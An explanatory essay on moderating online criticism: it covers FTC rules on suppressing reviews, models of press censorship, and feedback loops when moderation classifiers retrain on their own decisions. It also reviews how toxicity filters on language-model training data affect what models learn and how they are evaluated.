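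A rule on reviews, reproduced in the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), took effect in October 2024. It bans the use of groundless legal threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a review. It also bans a business from implying that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it is withholding some because of their ratings or negative sentiment. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

The second ban is about misleading customers, so a shop that openly displays only selected reviews doesn't seem to break it. It also covers only the parts of a business's site or platform meant for reviews, so it probably doesn't apply to comments under a Facebook advertisement.

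Businesses may still withhold reviews that are abusive, vulgar, defamatory, clearly false or unrelated to the product, provided they apply the same criteria to positive and negative reviews. This lets a shop protect its staff from insults, but a filter for vulgar language can still remove more negative reviews than positive ones, because few people swear in a five-star review. If the customers whose products have the most dangerous faults are also the angriest, as in the earlier example of fires and overheating, the filter could hide their reviews most often.

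Enforcement has been light so far. The FTC took its first public enforcement action under the rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The letters were not formal findings, and the published template doesn't show how many of them concerned hidden reviews.

### Rulers who censor bad news

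Dictators face a similar problem. A ruler who silences the press is safer from public anger but may not find out that local officials are stealing or incompetent. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue that rulers with plentiful natural resources are more likely to suppress the press and rely on secret police to control officials. Oil keeps bringing in money even if officials govern badly, so these rulers lose less when they don't hear about failure.

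Their model treats press freedom as all or nothing. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that a ruler can do better by permitting some investigative reporting on lower-level officials and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension. An early draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), sets out a version of the model in which events happen in this order:

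1. The government sets a cutoff *k*, the largest share of communities whose troubles the press may report. It also sets officials' wages and the punishment for any official whose community appears in a critical report.
2. Officials who get an opportunity for corruption decide whether to take it.
3. Each community finds out whether it is doing well or badly. This depends on its official's honesty and on national conditions that nobody observes directly.
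4. The press reports on discontented communities until it reaches the cutoff.
5. The government punishes the officials in the reports. Communities look at the total amount of bad news and decide whether to revolt.

If a share *d* of communities is discontented, the public sees the smaller of *d* and *k*. When *d* is larger than *k*, each discontented community has a *k*/*d* chance of appearing in the news. The rest stay hidden from the government as well as the public.

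#### The value of bad news

Honest officials sometimes preside over discontented communities too, so a critical report is only a hint of corruption. Let *g* be what an official gains from corruption. A punishment *p* deters it if

*p* × (chance of a report if corrupt − chance of a report if honest) ≥ *g*.

Censorship reduces both chances and the difference between them, so the government needs harsher punishments. These are increasingly costly to impose.

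In an invented country, if officials are honest, the share of communities that are discontented is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 40%. Corruption doubles the chance that an official's community is discontented. The chance that a revolt succeeds equals the share of communities that join, and discontented communities are willing to join if they think this chance is above 38%.

| Policy | Extra chance of a report for a corrupt official | Punishment needed | Revolt |
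|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 23 percentage points | 4.3 times the gain | When discontent is 40% |
| Report up to 20% | 17 percentage points | 6 times the gain | Never |
| Report nothing | None | No punishment works | Never |

With full reporting, everyone knows when discontent has reached 40%, and the discontented communities revolt. If reporting is cut off at 20%, the news looks the same whether discontent is 20% or 40%. A community that appears in the news considers both equally likely, so it expects a revolt by all discontented communities to have a 30% chance of success and stays quiet. A discontented community missing from the news can infer that the news is censored and that discontent is 40%. But these communities make up only 20% of the country, too few to revolt alone.

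Partial censorship keeps the ruler in power and keeps most officials afraid of the press. Total censorship also prevents a revolt, but officials then risk nothing by being corrupt. If one official in five has an opportunity for corruption and takes it, average discontent rises from 23% to 28%.

Hiding criticism harms the ruler most in a crisis, because the ruler hears least about local failures when people are closest to revolt. With a 20% cutoff and discontent at 40%, the ruler doesn't learn about half of the troubled communities. If tension rises and communities become willing to revolt at a 26% chance of success instead of 38%, the 20% cutoff is no longer safe, and the ruler has to lower it to 10%. At the same level of discontent, three-quarters of the troubled communities then go unreported, and the punishment needed to deter corruption rises to ten times the gain.

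#### Evidence from China

Lorentzen developed the model to explain why China permitted more investigative journalism from the early 1990s even though the Communist Party remained strong. He describes propaganda officials who let some critical reports on a subject appear and then stop further coverage. *Scaling Authoritarian Information Control* builds on the model and gives evidence that the state adjusts how much it censors. For example, the state banned "overly entertaining" television shows for a hundred days from August 2019 to mark the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic. This shows that censorship can vary with political events, but the banned shows were light entertainment, not criticism, and a ruler would learn little about failing officials from them.

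In the model, the press must keep to local problems, because free criticism of national politics would reveal how people feel about the regime. *A Randomized Experimental Study of Censorship in China* found that criticism of the state and its leaders routinely appeared on social media, while censors were much more likely to remove posts that could lead to collective action. As part of the study, the researchers set up their own site in China with the same censorship software as existing sites. The findings fit the model's focus on revolt, but not its division between local and national criticism.

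### From rulers to companies and platforms

A large company shares a problem with the government in Lorentzen's model. Its head office cannot watch every branch, supplier and customer service team, and the people responsible for a fault may prefer not to report it. Outside complaints are a check on them, and the model implies that this check matters most when other monitoring is weak. A manufacturer that already tracks returns, repairs and helpline calls loses less by filtering comments than one that relies on social media to learn about faults.

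Other assumptions fit companies less well. A revolt needs many participants, so the ruler benefits from keeping discontented people unaware of each other, but a customer can switch brands alone. Hiding complaints from customers therefore works mainly by keeping them ignorant of the product's faults, although boycotts and group lawsuits, like revolts, do need many participants.

The model also assumes that a ruler who hides bad news from the public stops receiving it too. A company can often hide criticism and still read it. Fashion Nova held its bad reviews in a queue that staff could read, and a brand can have its employees go through the comments it hides. Such a company gets the commercial benefit of censorship and loses the information only if its staff ignore the hidden comments, or if customers who get no response stop complaining. Either way, it is under less pressure to act, because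 a fault that customers don't know about reduces sales less.

In Lorentzen's model, the ruler suffers some of the harm from his own censorship, but a platform can hide criticism that matters mainly to someone else. If Facebook's own filter hides a complaint about a charger, it applies a threshold the manufacturer didn't choose, and the manufacturer may never learn that the complaint existed. Facebook doesn't make chargers, so it has little to lose from the missing report.

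Closed-loop moderation shares the danger of censoring most in a crisis, even if nobody wants to hide bad news. A filter that becomes stricter when hostile comments surge will react the same way to a harassment campaign and a bad batch of chargers. In the second case, it hides more complaints on the days when the manufacturer most needs to see them.

### When abuse drowns out feedback

The case against hiding criticism assumes that the target would otherwise read it. But people who receive constant abuse may stop reading comments, close the comment section or leave the site, and then they miss the useful complaints as well. On this view, a filter that hides some useful criticism can still leave the target better informed than no filter would.

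A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a company receives 1,000 comments a day, of which 600 are abusive and 20 report a fault. Staff have time to read 200, chosen at random, and find four fault reports on average. Suppose a filter then removes 540 of the abusive comments and, by mistake, five of the fault reports. Staff read 200 of the remaining 455 comments and find between six and seven fault reports on average. Although the filter removes a quarter of the fault reports, staff see more of them than before. They would see fewer only if they could read more than 750 comments a day without the filter. If abuse also makes staff read fewer comments, the filter helps even more.

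This can happen only where abuse makes up a large share of the comments. In the Trustpilot study, BrandBastion's software classified 46% of the comments as harmful, though this included spam. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's analysis of Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress, just over 1% were abusive. Filtering out 1% saves almost no reading time. But a few death threats could make a politician or an employee avoid the comments altogether, and a calculation based on reading time doesn't include that effect.

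Evidence that abuse changes behaviour comes mostly from studies of people who comment. In the Pew survey that Jigsaw cited, for example, some people had held back a post after seeing someone harassed. Rajadesingan (2026), in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, found that audience participation rose after AI-assisted moderation began, while the quality of published comments changed little overall. The most active commenters became more engaged, and the share of moderately active ones grew. More participation could mean more feedback for the people under discussion, but neither source measured whether those people read it.

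NIH is a documented case of an organisation falling behind on its comments, although the problem was volume and repetition more than abuse. Its filters reduced the number of comments on display, but the agency still did not review comments by hand. This shows a weakness in the argument, because a filter leaves the criticised party better informed only if someone uses the time saved to read the remaining comments.

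The argument also gives more support to filtering what the target sees than to filtering what everyone sees. A company can spare its staff the insults by sorting their inbox or using tools that pass on the substance of a complaint without the abuse, while leaving the original online for other customers. Hiding the comment from the public needs a separate justification, such as a threat against a named employee or the effect of abuse on other readers.

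## Moderation classifiers retrained on their own decisions

Hiding a complaint can also affect how a platform treats later complaints, because platforms train new classifiers on records of earlier moderation. They have good reason to retrain, since people keep finding new ways to phrase abuse. But if the records contain mistakes, the new classifier learns them as correct decisions.

### Posts that nobody checks

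*Selective labels* are training labels that exist only for cases where an earlier decision let someone check the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, and judges don't release defendants at random. The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on.

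A platform first decides whether to send a post to a human reviewer. Meta prioritizes posts that are severe, spreading quickly or likely to break a rule, and it trains its software on every decision its reviewers make. In August 2020, Facebook (2020) announced that its systems would remove more content automatically, and that reviewers would be less likely to look at minor reports about posts with few viewers. Reviewers may therefore never check the label on a post that has few viewers and that the software rates as unlikely to break a rule.

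A platform that stores removed posts has an advantage over a court, because someone can read the posts later, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Labels for removed posts are missing mainly because review costs money.

Automatic removals can cause a worse problem. If the software logs each one as a confirmed violation, the post is labeled without any person having checked it.

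### How an error becomes evidence

In an invented example, the phrase "someone will get burned" appears in 1,000 posts. Most are warnings about a charger, but 50 are abusive. The filter removes 300 of the posts, 40 of them abusive, and logs all 300 as violations, including the 260 false positives. The true rate of abuse is 5%, but a classifier trained on this log learns a rate of 30%.

The log also distorts tests. Suppose engineers test a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 50 abusive posts. Scored against the log, it finds only 40 of 300 violations, a recall of 13%, and wrongly flags ten harmless posts. The old filter matches the log completely, so the engineers would probably keep it.

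Users' reactions can make the log even more misleading. Suppose half the people who wrote the other 700 posts stop posting, perhaps because they saw similar warnings disappear, and the filter again removes 300 posts. The next log shows 300 violations among 650 posts, or 46%, even though nobody has become more abusive.

This increase depends on who leaves. If half the people whose posts the filter removed had left too, the log would contain 150 violations among 500 posts, still 30%. Self-censorship therefore raises the apparent rate of abuse only if bystanders withdraw at a higher rate than those people. That is possible, but the studies of user behaviour described earlier do not show that it is typical.

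Retraining on either log can turn a moderate error into an extreme one, and the threshold affects the direction. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the new classifier can use only the phrase, so it scores every post containing the phrase at the abuse rate in its training log. If the platform retrains on the first log, the posts score 0.30, the filter removes none of them, and the next log shows no abuse. If it retrains on the second, they score 0.46, the filter removes them all, and the next log shows 100% abuse.

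### When the loop grows and when it settles

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains this push to extremes with an example. In a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds show nurses and one-third show doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will call every new woman a nurse. If its labels go back into the training data, the share of women labeled as nurses rises. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the share stable, but it gets only 56% of the pictures right, compared with 67% for the first classifier.

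To study the loop in general, Taori and Hashimoto start with a dataset labelled by people. In each round, they add *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the current model, then train the next model on everything so far. They track a statistic such as the share of examples labelled "nurse". Let δ be the largest expected gap between this statistic in a model's output and in its training data. If the gap doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, the total drift away from the original human labels never exceeds

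((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ.

The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. In the second case, a classifier that overstates abuse by two percentage points could drift by up to ten points, however many times the platform retrains it. Without any new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

#### Three experiments

The loop did little harm in an image-recognition task where half the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a platform that tracked only accuracy would have missed the drift.

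Retraining on model-made labels increased gender bias in a task where models labelled the people in photographs of various activities. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities where the existing labels were mostly female, about 70% on average. The first model labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, the share rose to 97% when most of the new labels were model-made, and to 95% when half were. The formula could not rule out this increase, because adding twice the initial 20-point gap to 70% gives a limit above 100%. For activities with mostly male labels, the model's labels became more male.

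The last experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, more than the formula predicted from the first model's error. When GPT-2 instead drew words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, also made the search method much more stable, but made its predictions on new text far worse.

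A moderation filter resembles the unstable versions because it turns a score into a yes or no and logs the result. Logging the score instead might reduce the drift, provided the scores are calibrated. The formula also assumes that people keep posting the same kinds of things and that the human labels come from a random sample. Labels from an ordinary review queue don't come from a random sample. Reviewers could label half of all new training examples and still never see the harmless posts that the filter removes with high confidence.

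#### When users react to the model

Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases where a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, start from a 2020 theorem by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. It says that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

εβ / γ < 1.

ε measures how much the population changes when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ measures how clearly one model fits the data best. If the ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. If it is 1 or more, the model may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Retraining is therefore safer when users react weakly to the filter and one model clearly fits the data best.

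A stable model is the best fit to the population it has produced. That population could be a forum that most critics have left, so a stable model is not necessarily a good one.

The theorem also assumes that every case gets a label. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when some cases don't, retraining can produce the largest error the model's design permits, even if people never change their behaviour. Their example, put in terms of loans, has two groups of applicants who would all repay. The model has a single adjustable weight, which raises one group's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The lender accepts only the smaller group, 10% of applicants, and sees that they all repay. The next retraining therefore moves the weight straight to the highest value allowed, and the model rejects the other 90% with the lowest possible score. With labels for everyone, the best weight would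 have been zero. Real models have more than one weight, but their scores for groups without labels are also guesses.

### Evidence from working platforms

The evidence that errors grow comes from mathematics, simulations and public datasets. None of these studies followed a live platform through several rounds of retraining, which is hard for outsiders to do because platforms don't publish their training logs. Meta says it trains on its reviewers' decisions, but it doesn't say it treats unchecked removals as confirmed violations. That step in the example of the phrase is therefore an assumption.

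Platforms do use model-made labels, though. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok system in which large models label videos, and the labels help train the smaller models that moderate the site. The system accepts confident labels automatically and sends doubtful cases to people. This reduced human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, while matching the quality of human labels.

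TikTok also checks samples of the labels and feeds corrections from appeals back into the system, which should slow any drift. These checks matter because the best automatic labeller had a precision of only 70% on a clickbait test. Chen and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy but not whether errors built up from one model generation to the next.

Without human checks, model-made labels can be far off. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared language models with human raters on about 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Haiku flagged 22% of the comments as toxic, including 19% of those that people had considered acceptable. Qwen, an open model, flagged 57%, including 54% of the acceptable ones. These figures imply that the human raters had labeled only about 8% of the comments toxic. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would therefore learn from almost three times as many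 toxic examples as one trained on the human labels. Raising the cutoff until the model flags 8% would correct the total, but the model could still flag the wrong comments.

Some newer systems don't need retraining, but they can still repeat their own mistakes. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each post with a library of past cases. The system finds the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. If none is, a person decides.

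Logged decisions can become precedents for later ones, so a wrongful removal may contribute to the removal of the next similar post. An auditor can find the precedents responsible and correct their labels, and the correction takes effect without retraining, whereas in a conventional classifier the same error is spread over many weights. But humans audit only a sample of the logged labels. Lu and colleagues tested how well the system adapts to a new policy, not whether errors accumulate.

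At least one precaution against such a loop is documented outside moderation. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their translation software's output because they worried that later versions would train on it.

### Ways to break the loop

The simplest fix is to mark automatic removals as unchecked and leave them out of the training data. In the phrase example, the 260 false positives would then no longer count as abuse. This makes the dataset smaller, and the remaining labels are still selective because they come from posts that someone chose to review.

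#### Reviewing a random sample

A platform can also have people review posts chosen at random, whatever their score. A random 100 of the 1,000 posts with the phrase would contain about five abusive ones. Allowing for chance, finding five would put the true rate between 2% and 11%, enough to show that 30% is wrong. Reviewers can read stored copies of removed posts, so the platform doesn't have to put them back online.

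Reviewing random posts takes reviewers' time away from the normal queue. Suppose that 2% of all posts on a site are abusive, compared with half of the posts in the queue. Reviewers would find about 20 abusive posts in a thousand random ones, compared with about 500 in a thousand from the queue. If they reviewed the random posts instead, they would find about 480 fewer abusive posts, and those might stay online longer.

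Random review takes even more work when the problem is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of prompts to OpenAI's models. At that rate, reviewers would have to read 2,500 random items, on average, to find one. A random sample of the whole site would also be unlikely to include many posts with any particular phrase. Platforms can sample separately from groups of posts, such as those with similar wording or scores, but they have to know which groups to check.

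#### Weighting the reviewed cases

A platform can correct for the uneven selection if it knows each post's chance of being reviewed, which statisticians call a *propensity score*. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives a medical example. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their income and the severity of their symptoms, so the doctor's records contain too few people who are poor or mildly ill. Weighting each recorded case by 1 divided by its chance of being recorded corrects this imbalance.

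Suppose that reviewers check half of the 300 removed posts with the phrase and a tenth of the 700 that stayed up:

| | Reviewed | Abusive | Weight | Posts represented | Abusive posts represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 150 | 20 | 2 | 300 | 40 |
| Left up | 70 | 1 | 10 | 700 | 10 |
| Total | 220 | 21 | | 1,000 | 50 |

The unweighted abuse rate among the reviewed posts is 21 out of 220, or 9.5%, while weighting the posts gives 50 out of 1,000, the correct 5%.

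With weighting, reviewers check fewer harmless posts than they would in a purely random sample, but the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If reviewers checked only seven of the 700 posts that stayed up, each would count as 100 posts. They would usually find no abuse and estimate a rate of 4%, but a single abusive post would raise the estimate to 14%.

The method fails if some posts have no chance of review, because weights cannot make up for missing cases. In a lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues tested a related technique, a *doubly robust estimator*, which combines weights with predictions of the missing labels. Its results moved further from the correct ones over 400 rounds of retraining, possibly because a fixed cutoff decided which applicants got loans.

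Valdrighi and colleagues' own method did much better. For each rejected applicant, it sets upper and lower limits on the chance of repayment, based on similar applicants who got loans, and trains against the worst case within those limits. The limits depend on how much repayment rates differ between similar applicants. A lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, so they also tested estimating it from a small group accepted at random. This method therefore also benefits from some random selection.

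Weights can also be wrong if the log leaves out the reason for a review. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that adjustment can't remove the bias when past decisions depended on information that nobody recorded. For instance, moderators may have chosen comments to review because they knew the authors from earlier disputes. If the log contains only the text, two comments that look equally likely to be reviewed may have had very different chances of review.

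#### Reserving review capacity for learning

Lykouris and Weng treat human review as a limited resource that can either correct current decisions or improve future ones. Their basic rule, described earlier, weighs the software's mistakes on individual posts against delays in the review queue. The full model also counts the loss when the software misjudges a whole type of post because it has too few labels.

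A moderation system that considers only the present can fail to learn. Imagine a site with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. Text posts attract attention for much longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm. Reviewers work on the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so they never get to a video. The software's estimate of how harmful videos are therefore stays at zero, and it leaves them all online.

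This happens even though the system is designed to overestimate the benefit of reviewing unfamiliar types, much as Meta's bandit algorithm is. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, reviewers saw no videos.

The version with a reserved place in the queue avoids this. For each new post, the software calculates a range for the average harm of posts of that type. If the range clearly extends into both harmful and harmless values, the better decision is still uncertain, so the post takes the reserved place, if it is free, and goes to a reviewer before everything else. In the simulation, this version soon learned that videos were harmful.

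Each of these reviews delays all the other posts in the queue, but the system needs fewer of them as it learns. The theoretical maximum grows with the logarithm of time, so it is only 20% higher after a million steps than after 100,000. The benefit is small if videos lose their audience very quickly, because mistakes about them then do little harm, or if they last almost as long as text, because the simpler system reviews them anyway.

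In the phrase example, this method would show that most posts containing the phrase are harmless. The software would then leave them up by default, including any of the 50 abusive posts that reviewers didn't reach. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right and that no type of post becomes more or less harmful over time. If abusers later adopted the phrase, the software could keep treating it as harmless. A platform could reduce this risk by giving old labels less weight, but it would then have to pay for more reviews.

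#### Leaving some posts unrestricted

Stored copies can show whether a post broke a rule, but not what would have happened if it had stayed up. A platform has to exempt some posts that its filter would normally restrict to find out whether they start fights, warn other customers or lead the manufacturer to reply. It can choose these posts at random and compare them with the restricted ones. The Nextdoor trials did something similar with readers, leaving offensive posts visible to a control group.

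The cost is abuse that the platform could have stopped. Take the site from the first section's example, which receives a million comments. If it exempts a random 1% of the comments its filter would restrict, the results are:

| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments left visible | 120 | 180 |
| Innocent comments spared | About 20 | 490 |

The experiment does less harm relative to its benefits when the filter is strict and imprecise, because at the lower threshold it mostly spares harmless comments, while at the high threshold it mostly exposes people to abuse.

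Since one credible threat can do more harm than a hundred insults, a platform can exclude from the experiment anything its filter classifies as a threat. But the filter might classify "someone will get burned" as a threat, which would also exclude the warnings about the charger.

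## Toxicity filters in the training of language models

A complaint posted online may have to pass two filters before a language model can learn from it. The platform can remove it, and the developer who builds the training data can discard it. Developers use most of this data for *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, or corpus. They then adjust the model's behaviour in *post-training*, for example by training it on good answers.

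Posts from online platforms can make up much of a model's training data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) report in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that forums, social media and other conversations supplied half of the data for Google's PaLM model, but only 2% for Meta's first LLaMA. A developer who copies public web pages can still collect posts that a platform has demoted, since these remain online, but not posts that it has removed.

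In the earlier example, 17% of charger complaints concerned fires, and a filter that hid angry complaints reduced this share to 8%. If a stricter developer then discards four of the 90 remaining complaints about heat and two of the eight about fire, the share falls to about 7%. The model learns from data in which fires look less than half as common as they were.

### What developers remove

The crudest filters are word lists. C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, originally excluded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, so one swear word in one review could exclude a whole page of reviews. Longpre and colleagues applied the list to a version of C4 without this filter, which removed 21% of the data.

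Other developers filter text with classifiers such as Perspective, but this can remove good text. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average, and a separate classifier rated them higher in quality than documents with low scores. Of the types of text that Longpre and colleagues examined, books were the most toxic and among the best written.

Filtering remains common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other unsuitable material from the model's pretraining data. The model's developers plan more specific filters for individual harms.

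Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, checked four pretraining filters against human judgment, using web sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one, considering both the harm of keeping it and the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, for reasons that included preserving political viewpoints, practical information and first-person testimony. One filter, for instance, flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

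The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure is not an error rate for the whole web. The students saw single sentences, while a developer usually has to keep or discard a whole document. The audit also found a consistent bias. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

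### The trade-off in filter strength

Longpre and colleagues measured what a model gains and loses as the filter gets stricter. They filtered C4 at several Perspective toxicity thresholds and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. The table compares each model with one trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
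|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | No change | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Lowering the filter's threshold as far as 0.5 greatly reduced toxic output with a small loss in recognition. Lowering it to 0.3 reduced toxic output further but nearly tripled that loss. Most of the loss came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech. The model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the harder set, but by less than two points on two other tests.

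Longpre and colleagues trained every model further on each recognition task before testing it, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. A platform that builds its moderation software on a heavily filtered model could therefore make more mistakes in the cases that are hardest to judge.

The loss in question answering is harder to interpret, since stricter filters also leave less data. But the reduction in data can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and improved the results, as did a filter for low-quality text that removed 9%.

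### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge a corpus by the model it produces after post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

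Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E_i* = max |*v_i* · *v_j*|, over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with one of them.

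*Steering* reduces toxicity by pushing the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. If the directions for toxicity and disapproval overlap by 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from disapproval, which may make it less able to write a critical review. If the overlap is 0.2, the same correction does much less damage.

In a very small test model, Li and colleagues found that a concept became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. The Olmo results fit this idea, because software that read the model's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately if the model had trained on 4chan.

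The next table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
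| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was the less toxic of the two, although the difference was small when the correction was training on example answers.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the clean model's prediction error from 2.60 to 2.88. The 4chan model with weak steering had a lower error (2.65) and less toxicity (16.3 against 19.8) than the strongly steered clean model. The 4chan model's lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a much higher error of 3.23.

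Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

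No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment yet, and its billion-parameter models are tiny by current standards. 4chan is also a poor stand-in for legitimate criticism. The experiment suggests that a model needs examples of abuse to distinguish it from other text, but it did not test whether the model got better at distinguishing abuse from angry complaints.

### One tool for filtering, labelling and grading

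Both experiments used Perspective to grade the models' output, which was normal practice. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 18 of them critiques of the tool. Of the others, 83 evaluated it as a classifier, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers and for methods of making language models less toxic. They then tested the results with Perspective, or with benchmarks labelled by Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides Perspective's errors. If Perspective misclassifies a kind of harmless text as abuse, filtering removes that text from the corpus, the model generates less of it, and the model's Perspective score improves.

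Suppose two models each write 1,000 texts, 20 of them abusive, and Perspective flags 12 of each model's 20. The first model also writes 100 harmless replies that argue against hatred, while the second, trained on a filtered corpus, writes only 25. If Perspective wrongly flags 20% of such replies, as it did in the test by Gligorić and colleagues, it flags 32 texts by the first model and 17 by the second. The second model appears about half as toxic, although both wrote the same amount of abuse.

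Errors in the other direction also go unnoticed. A filter that misses politely worded hatred leaves it in the corpus, and the same tool doesn't count it when the model repeats it. A person who read a sample of the outputs could find both problems.

Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on how researchers used the tool, and have not measured how much error the loop adds. The loop affects some evidence more than other evidence. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the output, so their 52% reduction in toxic output partly measures how well the model avoids text that Perspective scores as toxic. Their recognition tests used other labels, so the evidence that filtering weakens recognition is more independent of Perspective than the evidence that it reduces toxic output. Li and colleagues graded output with Perspective but chose their toxic text by its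 source, so the loop only partly affects their experiment.

#### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether models produce abuse. The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. In February 2023, Perspective rated 49% fewer openings toxic, according to the paper, though its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) imply 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

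The retrained version may have been more accurate, but its results could not be compared with earlier ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in a public benchmark, 24 changed rank. An OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, though its text had not changed. Retraining could also loosen a corpus filter. A developer who kept the threshold at 0.5 would have removed about half as many of these openings in 2023 as in 2020.

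Nobody will be able to repeat such checks after Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. They recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose exact version anyone can download.

Its influence will outlast it, because other tools were trained on Jigsaw's data. They include Detoxify, a popular open classifier, and one of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited. A developer who filters training data with one of these tools and grades the model with another would still rely on Jigsaw's data for both.

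### When filtering wins

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer wants a model to lack some knowledge altogether. Post-training often hides an ability without removing it, so an attacker may be able to restore it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, the largest models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered model.

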